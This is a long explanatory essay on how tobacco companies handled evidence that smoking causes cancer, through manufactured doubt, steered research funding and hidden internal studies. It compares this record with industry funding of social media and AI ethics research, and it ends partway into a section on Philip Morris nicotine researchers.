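# Tobacco industry conduct, profit and public health: what the case teaches about technology and AI companies

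## Cigarettes, lung cancer and what the companies knew

Cigarettes kill a large share of long-term smokers, and American cigarette companies publicly denied this for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Some of their scientists had accepted the medical evidence. Outsiders learned this decades later, when lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. Few industries have left such a full record of what their staff privately thought about a harmful product.

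That record is why critics cite tobacco when they accuse another industry of putting profit before health. Since about 2017 they have compared technology companies to tobacco companies, first social media platforms and more recently AI developers, meaning companies that train and sell general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The strength of the comparison depends a good deal on what happened in the tobacco case, which began with a rise in deaths that doctors could not explain.

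### How researchers tied cigarettes to lung cancer

England and Wales recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained some of the increase but could hardly explain all of it, since recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in cities with the best hospitals. The main suspected causes were tobacco and air pollution from car exhaust, tarred roads and coal fires.

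Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, tested both ideas with a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, both smoked, and according to Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, both expected the cause to be roads and traffic. Their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and, for each one, a cancer-free patient of the same sex and about the same age, nearly always in the same hospital. Doll and Hill counted anyone who had ever smoked one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker.

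Almost all the men in both groups smoked, but there were fewer non-smokers among those with lung cancer (2 of 649) than among those without it (27 of 649). The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 in the first group and 622 to 27 in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 14, which for a rare disease means that a smoker is roughly 14 times as likely to get it as a non-smoker. Doll and Hill did not report that number because the method for calculating and interpreting it did not yet exist. Thun gives the figure in retrospect and considers it too high to dismiss as bias. Heavy smoking was also more common among the cancer patients. Of those who smoked, 26.0% had 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the smokers without lung cancer.

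Interviewers who knew which patients had lung cancer might have pressed them harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this bias because the interviewers had questioned 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have the disease. If the interviewers had been inflating the answers, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers too, but their habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer. Doll and Hill also reported an awkward finding, that inhaling seemed to make no difference, but still concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing lung cancer.

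Ernst Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a St Louis surgeon and heavy smoker, had published a similar American study four months earlier. Of their 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of comparable hospital patients. Just over half of the men with cancer smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1% of the other group. Thun puts the relative risk in that study at nearly 7. Graham gave up smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

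Few doctors believed any of this at first. Most of them smoked, and the case-control design was unfamiliar. In an interview archived by Cancer World (2017), Doll recalled that apart from one senior official and one or two others "practically no-one believed our conclusions". Repeating the study seemed pointless, so Doll and Hill began a cohort study, in which researchers first record the habits of a large group and then track who dies of what. This avoids the problem of sick people misremembering their past. They chose British doctors, who were easy to trace. Within two and a half years, 37 had died of lung cancer, none of them a non-smoker. After four and a half years, the annual death rate from lung cancer among the male doctors was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and higher still for heavy smokers. American cohort studies had much the same results.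 In one study of 249,000 holders of government life insurance, regular cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers.

In the laboratory, Wynder, Graham and their colleague Adele Croninger collected tar from a smoking machine and painted it on the skin of mice for an average of 71 weeks. Roughly half the animals developed tumours. TIME's *Medicine* column quoted Graham as saying that the experiments had proved "beyond any doubt" that something in cigarette smoke can produce cancer. An experiment on mouse skin could not by itself show what cigarettes did to people, but it did answer the complaint that the human evidence was merely statistical.

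The official verdict on smoking came on 11 January 1964. Luther Terry, the Surgeon General (the head of the US Public Health Service), had appointed a committee of ten experts, none of whom had taken a position on tobacco. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* recounts that Terry also invited the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, to nominate members. The committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles. According to *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland, Farber and colleagues, 2024), it nearly collapsed in May 1963 when it learned that officials had abruptly shortened its timetable.

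In *Summaries and Conclusions* (1964), the committee wrote that a statistical link was not enough to establish cause, and that it also wanted supporting evidence from animal experiments and autopsies. It pooled seven cohort studies covering 1,123,000 men, of whom 37,391 had died. Cigarette smokers died at 1.68 times the rate of non-smokers overall, and at 10.8 times the rate from lung cancer. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and fell after quitting. In the two studies that had asked about inhaling, inhalers did worse, which partly resolved the odd finding of 1950. The committee concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and that its effect "far outweighs all other factors".

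The report was more cautious on other points. It did not treat the link between smoking and coronary disease as proven, but said it was prudent to act as if it were. It classed smoking as a habit, not an addiction. It also set aside two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. The history *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* explains that the studies were flawed because the company had compared people fit enough to hold a job with the whole population, including the sick, and had no record of which workers smoked.

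Public opinion followed. In 1958, 44% of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer; by 1968, 78% did.

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). A study in *The Lancet*, reported in the Jamaica Observer's *Second-hand smoke causes nearly 1.7M deaths globally* (2026), puts the total for 2023 at about 8 million. Both figures are estimates, because no one can tell whether cigarettes caused a particular death from heart disease. WHO's brochure on its tobacco treaty, *FCTC 2030*, states that tobacco kills up to half of the users who do not quit. According to *Tobacco smoking and all-cause mortality in a large Australian cohort study* (2015), about 45% of Australian men aged 45 who smoke will die before they reach 75, compared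 with 19% of non-smokers.

### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

By the end of 1953, cigarette consumption had dipped and tobacco shares had fallen. *Reader's Digest* had run an article called "Cancer by the Carton" a year before, and a new study had reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice. On 15 December Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, and the heads of other leading manufacturers, including Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson, met the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Liggett & Myers stayed out because it preferred to ignore the controversy.

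John W. Hill, who ran the firm, thought a flat denial would convince nobody. He planned to present the question as an active scientific controversy. The companies would call for more research, pay for some of it through a new joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and draw attention to the qualified scientists who still had doubts. This was the start of what later writers call manufactured doubt, a deliberate effort to make a well-supported scientific finding look unsettled to the public, courts or lawmakers.

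The plan's first product was a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954 and reached an estimated 43 million people. In it the companies said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on which one mattered, and that there was no proof that cigarettes were one of them. They argued that the statistics linking smoking to the disease could apply equally well to many other features of modern life, and said they believed their products were not injurious to health.

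They also accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to cooperate closely, as they said they always had, with the people whose job was to protect public health.

This was less dishonest in January 1954 than hindsight suggests, at least on the science. The first results from the study of British doctors were still some months off, and many eminent physicians with no tie to the industry remained unconvinced. Thun writes that people at the time found the early case-control studies "provocative rather than conclusive". A company could have said in good faith that the matter was open. It could not keep saying so in good faith in 1964 and for decades after that, and the industry did not publicly acknowledge a causal link until 1999. Whether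 the companies kept their promises is a separate question, which does not depend on the state of epidemiology in 1954.

### What company scientists wrote

The internal papers are directly relevant to whether the companies acted in good faith. In February 1953, eleven months before the advertisement, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, wrote a survey of the published cancer research for the company. He concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. The survey shows that a cigarette company had the case against its product on file, written by its own employee, before it told the public there was no proof. It is one chemist's reading of the literature, however, and does not establish what the chief executive believed.

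In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American company laboratories and research institutes. They reported that all but one of the people they had talked to believed that smoking causes lung cancer, in the sense that it is an indispensable link in some chain of events leading to the disease. Their report is stronger evidence than Teague's because it describes opinion across the industry's research community and the three scientists had no reason to exaggerate. In 1962, before the Surgeon General's committee had met, Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, told the company that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

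In a memo of May 1972, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, described to its president the strategy that the industry had followed for nearly twenty years. One element of it was "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer complained that the strategy no longer worked well enough.

### How the papers became public

In 1994, thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson documents arrived, unsolicited, at the University of California, San Francisco. Many were scientific studies on nicotine and the health effects of smoke. The company sued to get them back. In May 1995, a court ruled that the university could make them available. The California Supreme Court turned down the company's appeal, and the university released them.

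Lawsuits brought out far more of the companies' documents. Mississippi, Minnesota, Florida and Texas sued the manufacturers to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, other states joined in, and the companies had to produce their files during the litigation. The 1998 settlement with 46 states required them to make those files public, and a federal racketeering judgment in 2006 extended the requirement to documents from later cases, until 2021. Some of the settlement money paid for a permanent library of the documents in San Francisco.

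The archive, now called Truth Tobacco Industry Documents, holds more than 19 million documents, including strategy memos, laboratory reports, marketing plans and transcripts of testimony. It also holds thousands of video and audio tapes, some of which record focus groups and internal meetings. Nearly 7 million pages come from British American Tobacco. Newer collections cover the e-cigarette company Juul.

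These papers are valuable historical evidence because people wrote them for colleagues, without expecting outsiders to read them, so they reveal intentions that no epidemiological study could. But litigation shaped the collection. Lawyers asked for whatever might help to prove or disprove liability, and companies withheld some papers as confidential legal advice. Historians then choose from the 19 million papers, and they quote damning sentences more often than dull ones. A single memo may record only what one employee thought that week. It is stronger evidence if other documents agree with it, or if the company went on to do what its author proposed. These limits don't weaken the medical case, which rests on published studies.

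### The comparison with technology companies

The comparison between technology companies and cigarette companies had reached a mass audience by May 2017, when the television host Bill Maher called the owners of social media "tobacco farmers in T-shirts". In January 2018 Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said at Davos that governments should regulate Facebook as they had regulated cigarettes. The most quoted version came from Tim Kendall, Facebook's former director of monetisation, who told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 24 September 2020 that the company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook" and had worked to make its product addictive from the outset. He said cigarette makers had added sugar and menthol so that smokers could hold the smoke in for longer, and he likened these additives to Facebook's photo tagging and likes. His comparison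 was about product design and had little to do with hidden science or manufactured doubt. He was also speaking from memory about a job that had ended in 2010.

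## Paying for outside research

The cigarette companies kept one of their promises in the Frank Statement by paying for research. In 1986 their joint research body announced that it had spent more than $130 million on independent science, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare the tobacco and technology industries in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They accept both numbers and agree that much of the work was sound, but they object to how the companies chose what to fund and how they used the research afterwards.

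### How the Tobacco Industry Research Committee worked

The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, on John W. Hill's advice, and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. The sugar industry had run a similar body since 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that the sugar body's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, joined the tobacco committee in 1954 as associate scientific director.

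The committee publicly said its purpose was to find out whether smoking caused lung cancer. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero concludes from Brown & Williamson's internal papers that the committee's real purpose was public relations.

Money reached scientists by two routes. The ordinary route was to apply for a grant, and a Scientific Advisory Board of respected researchers reviewed the application much as a public funding body would. The other route, known as "special projects", bypassed the board. Tobacco industry lawyers picked these projects and helped to design them and spread the results. From 1966 the lawyers made many of the council's funding decisions directly. Bero puts spending on special projects between 1972 and 1991 at $14.6 million or more, a small sum compared with the $130 million the council had announced by 1986. The companies' law firms also paid for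 research themselves, some of it on whether genes, stress or low-protein diets could account for illnesses that doctors blamed on smoking.

In the racketeering case *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, federal judge Kessler (2006) discussed the special projects under a heading about joint research "directed by defendants' executives and lawyers".

Most of the council's money went to research that had little to do with the health effects of smoking, the subject it was supposed to study. This suited the companies. The people who decided on grants, usually lawyers, refused proposals that assumed smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. General research on the biology of cancer was safer because it was unlikely to implicate cigarettes. It also earned goodwill that the companies could use in court. At a cigarette liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities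 and medical schools that had received council grants.

In April 1978 Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote to his chairman that the council had begun as a public relations effort and had also fulfilled a legal responsibility. Its special projects, he wrote, were meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify in lawsuits or before legislators. Addison Yeaman, who also served as the company's general counsel, called the council the "best and cheapest insurance" the industry could buy, according to the wiki SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*.

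The best-known sentence in the tobacco archive, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 Brown & Williamson planning paper. Its author thought doubt was the best means of competing with the facts already in the public's mind. The paper proposed public messaging for one company and did not deal with research grants, but it helps explain why tobacco companies paid for so much science that settled nothing. They didn't need a study that cleared cigarettes as long as they could say that research was still going on.

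Some serious researchers took the industry's money. Ernst Wynder, whose early studies had helped link smoking to lung cancer, later accepted money from Philip Morris. In his papers he routinely acknowledged the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society but consistently left out Philip Morris.

### Second-hand smoke

During the 1970s the companies began to worry about second-hand smoke, the smoke that non-smokers breathe. If it was harmful, governments would have a reason to restrict smoking in workplaces and public buildings, and smokers would buy fewer cigarettes. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. In 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that it caused disease.

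In 1988 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which copied the council's two routes to funding. A science advisory board reviewed ordinary applications, while a board of tobacco executives reviewed a separate set of projects. Between 1989 and 1993 the centre awarded $11.2 million to ordinary projects, 70% of which studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It awarded $4.0 million to the executives' projects, and almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke. Most of them measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its effects on their health. Bero suggests that the companies wanted data to support their claim that non-smokers breathe too little smoke to be seriously harmed.

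The executives left the harmless subjects to outside reviewers and kept the dangerous one for themselves, which is hard to explain as an accident. Six scientists funded by the centre later testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position. Government agencies also heard repeatedly about one of the centre's studies, which had concluded that good ventilation could keep the air clean despite moderate smoking. A congressional subcommittee investigated and found altered and fabricated data in the study.

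Philip Morris also recruited scientists in secret. In what it called Project Whitecoat, it looked for European scientists with no previous connection to tobacco companies who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. According to notes of an industry meeting in London in February 1988, the company planned a team in each key country, organised by a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. The teams would review the literature or do research to "keep the controversy alive". *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* describes a similar programme in that region. The law firm Covington & Burling paid the consultants, and the companies encouraged them to seek research commissions from governments, which would make the group more credible. The companies had good reason to hide the payments, because experts were more persuasive when they had no visible link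 to tobacco.

Three companies paid for a Japanese study to support their main argument against Hirayama, that some of his "non-smokers" had really smoked. Covington & Burling managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it. The published paper acknowledged industry money but named only one author, the consultant Peter Lee. E. Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had kept the data. In 2005 he reported that Lee's analysis had left out data that did not support the industry's argument, and that the full data changed the conclusion. Lee also co-wrote an industry-funded review of smoking and sudden infant death. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares the review's drafts with the published article and examines Philip Morris executives' comments on the first draft.

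The 1998 settlement closed the council and the centre, but cigarette companies kept funding science. In 2000 Philip Morris started a new programme with much the same structure as the centre, and three of its six advisers had been affiliated with the centre. *An analysis of research grants allocated to researchers* (Shiga, Nakagawasai and colleagues, 2024) reports that a foundation funded by Japan Tobacco was still awarding research grants in Japan in 2018. *How the tobacco industry is renewing its assault on science*, by the anti-smoking group Truth Initiative, reports that the maker of Juul e-cigarettes sponsored a special issue of a health journal to present research it had paid for.

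In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero tested whether tobacco industry money was associated with different conclusions in 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. They scored each review for quality and recorded its topic, its year, whether it was peer reviewed and whether its author was affiliated with the industry. Of the 31 reviews by affiliated authors, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

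The odds of concluding that passive smoking was not harmful were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, an odds ratio of about 94. After adjusting for the other factors, Barnes and Bero arrived at 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a very strong association. Affiliated authors reached this conclusion 94% of the time and the others 13% of the time, which is about seven times as often. The odds ratio is much larger than seven because the conclusion was not rare.

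None of the other factors predicted what a review concluded. The estimate for quality, however, was so imprecise that the study could easily have missed a real effect. The study also could not show whether money had changed the authors' minds or whether the companies had hired people who already agreed with them, though someone relying on the reviews would have been misled in either case.

### How honest research can mislead

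The companies could influence science without corrupting anyone if they mostly hired people who already agreed with them. Bero notes that company-funded research tends to favour its funder but is not consistently worse in method than other research. In 2017, the philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described a mechanism that would produce this pattern. In what they called industrial selection, a company shifts a field's results by funding researchers whose honest methods already tend to favour it.

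Suppose a product causes 10 extra cases of an illness per 1,000 users, but most appear only after years of use. Twenty research groups study the question, and each publishes one paper a year. Ten run short studies, which find 2 extra cases per 1,000 on average. The other ten follow people for years and find all 10. The average finding in the field is 6.

The company now funds the ten groups that run short studies, and each group uses the money to publish three papers a year. Nobody changes a method or a result, but the average across all 40 papers falls to 4 extra cases, because 30 papers now report 2 and only 10 report 10.

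| | Papers a year finding 2 extra cases | Papers a year finding 10 extra cases | Average finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company's money | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| With the company's money | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| After the money ends | 15 | 5 | 4 |

The last row shows the result if universities have meanwhile hired in proportion to published papers, so that 15 of the 20 groups now run short studies. The company can then stop paying without changing the average. A reviewer would notice the problem by sorting the papers by length of study, but not by averaging them. The company can choose whom to fund by reading old papers and seeing whose results it likes, without knowing the truth about its product.

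*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became leaders in their field because of this funding.

Distraction research is sound research that a company funds because it points to causes of a harm other than the company's product. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer, and funded work on whether keeping pet birds raised the risk. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so nobody could refute the asbestos studies, but the studies could still leave people with the impression that cigarettes were only one of many possible causes. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* describes the early research committee as looking for alternative explanations of cancer.

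Bak-Coleman and O'Connor argue that technology companies use research to draw attention to what users do and away from how the product works. A Facebook study, for instance, attributed political polarisation more to users than to the algorithm that selects their posts. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and other "nudges" that discourage people from sharing false content. Such research may well be useful, and the companies may have paid for it because they wanted less false content on their platforms. The argument depends on whether they neglected research on the platforms themselves.

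### Company money in technology research

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla named their paper "The Grey Hoodie Project" after the tobacco industry's Project Whitecoat. They searched the published CVs of computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from 14 large technology companies. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Of these, 19 had received a grant or award from one of these companies at some point, 14 had not, and 16 had not published enough information to tell.

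Abdalla and Abdalla report this as 58%, which is 19 of the 33 whose funding they could establish. The true figure could be from 39%, if none of the other 16 had company money, to 71%, if all of them did. If student fellowships, internships and past jobs are included, 32 of the 33 had some financial link. This measure is very broad, since it treats a summer internship twenty years ago much like a current grant.

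The result is less striking when compared with funding for other professors. Of the 83 AI researchers at the four universities whose funding was known, 48 (58%) had also received company money, as had 52% of all the computer scientists. There is little sign, then, that the companies singled out people who studied ethics. They funded computer science generally, and AI ethics researchers worked in the same departments. Still, a grant from Google matters more when the recipient's job is to judge Google's conduct than when it is to design faster chips. The data also cover only four elite universities and stop in early 2020, before ChatGPT was released. They provide a historical baseline but don't show who pays for research on AI ethics or AI safety today.

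The evidence on social media is better and more recent. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them or collaborated with their employees. They called a tie disclosable if it fell within the three to five years that the journal asks authors to report.

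By this measure, 49% of the papers had a disclosable tie. Readers could have identified ties in only 20% of the papers, even counting author affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not accuse the researchers of concealment. In their 2025 paper, they had suggested that norms in the field are lax and that researchers often think such ties are irrelevant.

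The ties were concentrated in relatively few people. Only 21% of the authors had any, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total years of company support. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. Many of the people who decide what gets published had ties too. About a third of the papers with an academic editor were handled by one with a recent tie, and none of the published papers disclosed the editor's tie.

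The most quoted figure, that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie, is partly an extrapolation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 194 papers (66%) had an author or editor with a tie. Journals rarely name reviewers, so the researchers assumed that each remaining paper had two and estimated how many of those papers had a reviewer with a tie. They based the estimate on the 82 reviewers whose names were public, 30% of whom had ties, but reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical. A "tie" could be anything from a large grant to one joint paper with a Microsoft employee, and it counted even if the study was about another company's platform.

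However, when the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that only 14% of the years of company funding listed there could have been found in public data, so the 49% figure looks more like a minimum. They have not released their data because it would identify individuals, so outsiders cannot easily check the count.

The paper also found that company ties varied by topic. It sorted the 295 papers into five groups according to the sources they cited. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, where harms from the platforms themselves would be most likely to show up. This is roughly the pattern distraction research would produce. In the other three groups, which covered mental health, political behaviour and social networks, ties were about as common as in the field as a whole. The mental health result fits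 the distraction explanation less well, because a company trying to steer research away from its worst problems would have had good reason to steer it away from mental health first.

### From ties to bias

Barnes and Bero compared the conclusions of affiliated and unaffiliated authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared which topics researchers with and without company ties studied, and say that they did not test for bias in findings within a topic. The technology evidence is therefore weaker on the most important question, whether researchers with company ties reach different conclusions. It shows that these ties are common and poorly disclosed, and that researchers who have them tend to study different subjects, but not that a scientist with Meta funding is more likely to find social media harmless.

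A defender of the companies could add that they work with the most prominent researchers, who would publish in top journals anyway. The 2026 study cannot rule this out, because it does not establish whether prominence attracts company money or company money creates prominence. The skew in topics may also have an innocent explanation. After 2016, politicians and journalists pressed the platforms to act on misinformation, and funding research on it was an obvious response. But industrial selection does not depend on motives. If companies support some lines of research more than others, those lines will grow faster, whatever the companies' reasons. Counting ties to companies cannot show whether this has distorted what the field believes about social media.

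People can also use funding as an excuse to ignore results they dislike. *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, written by a passive-smoking researcher whose work had come under attack, makes this complaint. It accuses a leading critic, Jonathan Samet, of failing to disclose his own competing interests, and notes that he had testified against the industry in the Minnesota tobacco trial. Researchers who study technology funding have ties to the industry as well. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google. Jevin West, a co-author of the 2026 study, had been named on a $50,000 Meta grant, though he received no money from it. Both papers disclose these ties. A tie is a reason to check a study more carefully, but it doesn't show that the study is wrong.

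When a campaign group criticised Google's funding of academics in 2017, Google questioned the group's work because Oracle, a rival, had paid for it. It is hard to argue that Oracle's money taints research on Google but Google's own money does not.

Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies are trying to influence academia. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because courts forced the companies to hand over internal documents. The nearest equivalent for Google is the account of a former employee in its policy and public relations department, who said publicly that they had deliberately used a professor to influence policy. One person's account is weak evidence about a company of Google's size, and Google has denied that policy influence drives its work with universities.

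The lack of documents is little reassurance. In 1970 an outsider would have seen that the Council for Tobacco Research had a board of distinguished scientists and a long list of respectable papers. Anyone who guessed at the lawyers' role would have been right but unable to prove it. But plenty of industries fund universities for ordinary reasons, such as recruiting students and solving technical problems, and the fact that tobacco companies had a hidden plan does not show that other companies have one.

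The biggest practical difference between the two cases is access. Doll and Hill could interview patients about smoking without a cigarette company's permission, but a researcher who wants to know what an algorithm showed to millions of people usually needs the platform's help. AI research also requires computing power that few universities can afford. Academics would know less about these products if they refused all cooperation, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want a complete separation between companies and universities.

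But researchers' dependence on companies for data gives those companies a kind of influence that the tobacco industry never had. For example, Meta worked with outside academics to study the 2020 US election. The academics published their plans in advance, which is meant to stop researchers from quietly changing the analysis to get a better result. But Meta had 63 temporary measures against harmful content in place, which it did not disclose when the studies came out. These measures reduced harmful content during the study period, so the academics were not studying the platforms in their usual state. In a 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

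They also object that the collaboration held evidence of harm to a stricter standard than Meta's own researchers had applied to evidence of benefit. One study found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect, was 0.015. After the researchers corrected for the number of things they had tested, it rose to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, and they did not count the result as significant. In an earlier study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers had accepted anything below 0.1. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the academics did nothing wrong by doing it.

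Even willing companies can provide poor data. Researchers in an earlier Meta programme, Social Science One, waited almost two years for their data. Several papers had appeared before it emerged that the dataset left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

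A newer project, run by Meta and the non-profit Center for Open Science, offers four outside laboratories data about teenage users. The journals involved will publish the results whatever they are, which removes one common source of bias. But the laboratories are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw, engaged with or shared, although Meta has that information and its own staff have already studied it. The laboratories will therefore be unable to detect any harm that comes from particular kinds of post, such as those about dieting or body shape.

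## Keeping internal findings secret

A company has limited power over outside scientists, but it can control its internal research on its own product and need not publish the results. Keeping such work confidential is often harmless. For example, a drug company that delays a paper until it has a patent deceives nobody. The cigarette companies' secrecy was worse because for decades they told the public there was no proof of harm while they held unpublished results that pointed to it.

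### The animal laboratories

A company can most reliably avoid damaging results by not doing the research. By the 1960s the large American tobacco companies seem to have had an informal understanding, known as the gentleman's agreement, that none of them would do in-house biological research on cigarettes or compete on health. This served all of them, because a company that advertised a safer cigarette would imply that other cigarettes were dangerous, and a bad result in one company's files could help people suing the rest.

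Much of the evidence for the agreement comes from passing remarks. SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development* quotes a 1968 memo by Helmut Wakeham, the company's director of research. Wakeham believed that some competitors were expanding their biological work "in spite of previous arrangements within the tobacco industry", and he wanted Philip Morris to gather its own data to counter public health studies. The memo suggests that an arrangement existed and that some companies were already breaking it.

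In December 1969 an R. J. Reynolds scientist told someone at an industry meeting that rats had developed emphysema after exposure to the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes. Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* reproduces the listener's memo. According to the memo, the scientists had also looked for other changes, apparently without finding any. In March 1970 Reynolds closed the laboratory and dismissed 26 researchers. The memo is second-hand and the timing doesn't prove a motive, but if Reynolds wanted to know whether its cigarettes damaged lungs, the emphysema finding was an obvious reason to continue the research.

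Philip Morris sent its work abroad in the early 1970s, when it bought a laboratory in Cologne, the Institut für Biologische Forschung (INBIFO), through a Swiss subsidiary. Its scientists compared mainstream smoke, which a smoker draws through the cigarette, with sidestream smoke, which drifts off the burning end and makes up most of second-hand smoke. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* quotes one of their reports, which found that rats that had breathed mainstream smoke recovered by the next morning, while those that had breathed sidestream smoke still had shaggy fur and made whistling and rattling sounds. The sidestream group also had worse damage to the lining of the nose. The scientists would have had to triple the concentration of particles in mainstream smoke to get similar reactions.

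Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor whom Philip Morris paid $150,000 a year as a consultant, discussed the nasal damage in a letter to Thomas Osdene, the company's chief scientist. *Sidestream cigarette smoke effects on cardiovascular responses in conscious rats* puts sidestream smoke at two to six times as toxic per gram as mainstream smoke, depending on the effect measured. The rat experiments could not settle the dispute over second-hand smoke, because toxicity per gram does not show how much smoke a non-smoker in a restaurant breathes in. But the results were highly relevant, and Philip Morris kept them secret while it argued in public that the risk was unproven.

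### Lawyers and documents

American law lets clients withhold confidential legal advice and material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Neither protection covers an ordinary laboratory report merely because someone has sent it to a lawyer. Cigarette companies tried to extend these protections to their scientific research.

*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced a series of papers on the leaked Brown & Williamson documents, which describe efforts to avoid liability suits and manipulate internal research. Several came from a company lawyer, Kendrick Wells. In 1979 Wells considered ways to route scientific reports from the parent company, British American Tobacco, through lawyers so that Brown & Williamson could claim privilege. In January 1985 he described a plan to remove biological studies from the research files as "deadwood", box them up and perhaps ship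 them overseas. He advised that nobody make notes or lists of what they removed, apparently to conceal it.

Some of the documents that lawyers kept secret were legitimate legal work. SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only* quotes a draft review of nicotine research for Philip Morris, in which an outside lawyer warned that one study strengthened the case that smoking is an addiction. Lawyers are supposed to tell clients how a study may affect a lawsuit. The company therefore had a reasonable claim to keep the review private, embarrassing as it was, but it had no such claim to the study itself.

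In her 2006 racketeering judgment, Judge Kessler found many of these accusations to be true. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) quotes her conclusion that, over about fifty years, different companies at different times suppressed, concealed and terminated research and destroyed documents. Mooney's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her criticism of the lawyers, who devised policies for destroying documents and made baseless claims of privilege.

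During that case, the court found in 2004 that eleven senior Philip Morris executives had broken its order to preserve documents, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Philip Morris Supporting File Archive Index*. It barred them from testifying and fined the company $250,000 for each, or $2.75 million in total. Breaking the order was serious misconduct, but it doesn't show that any of the lost documents concerned science.

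### DeNoble, Mele and the rats

The best-documented case of a cigarette company blocking publication involves Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, who studied nicotine at Philip Morris's research centre in Richmond, Virginia. DeNoble gave his account under oath in the racketeering case, as an unpaid government witness (*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*).

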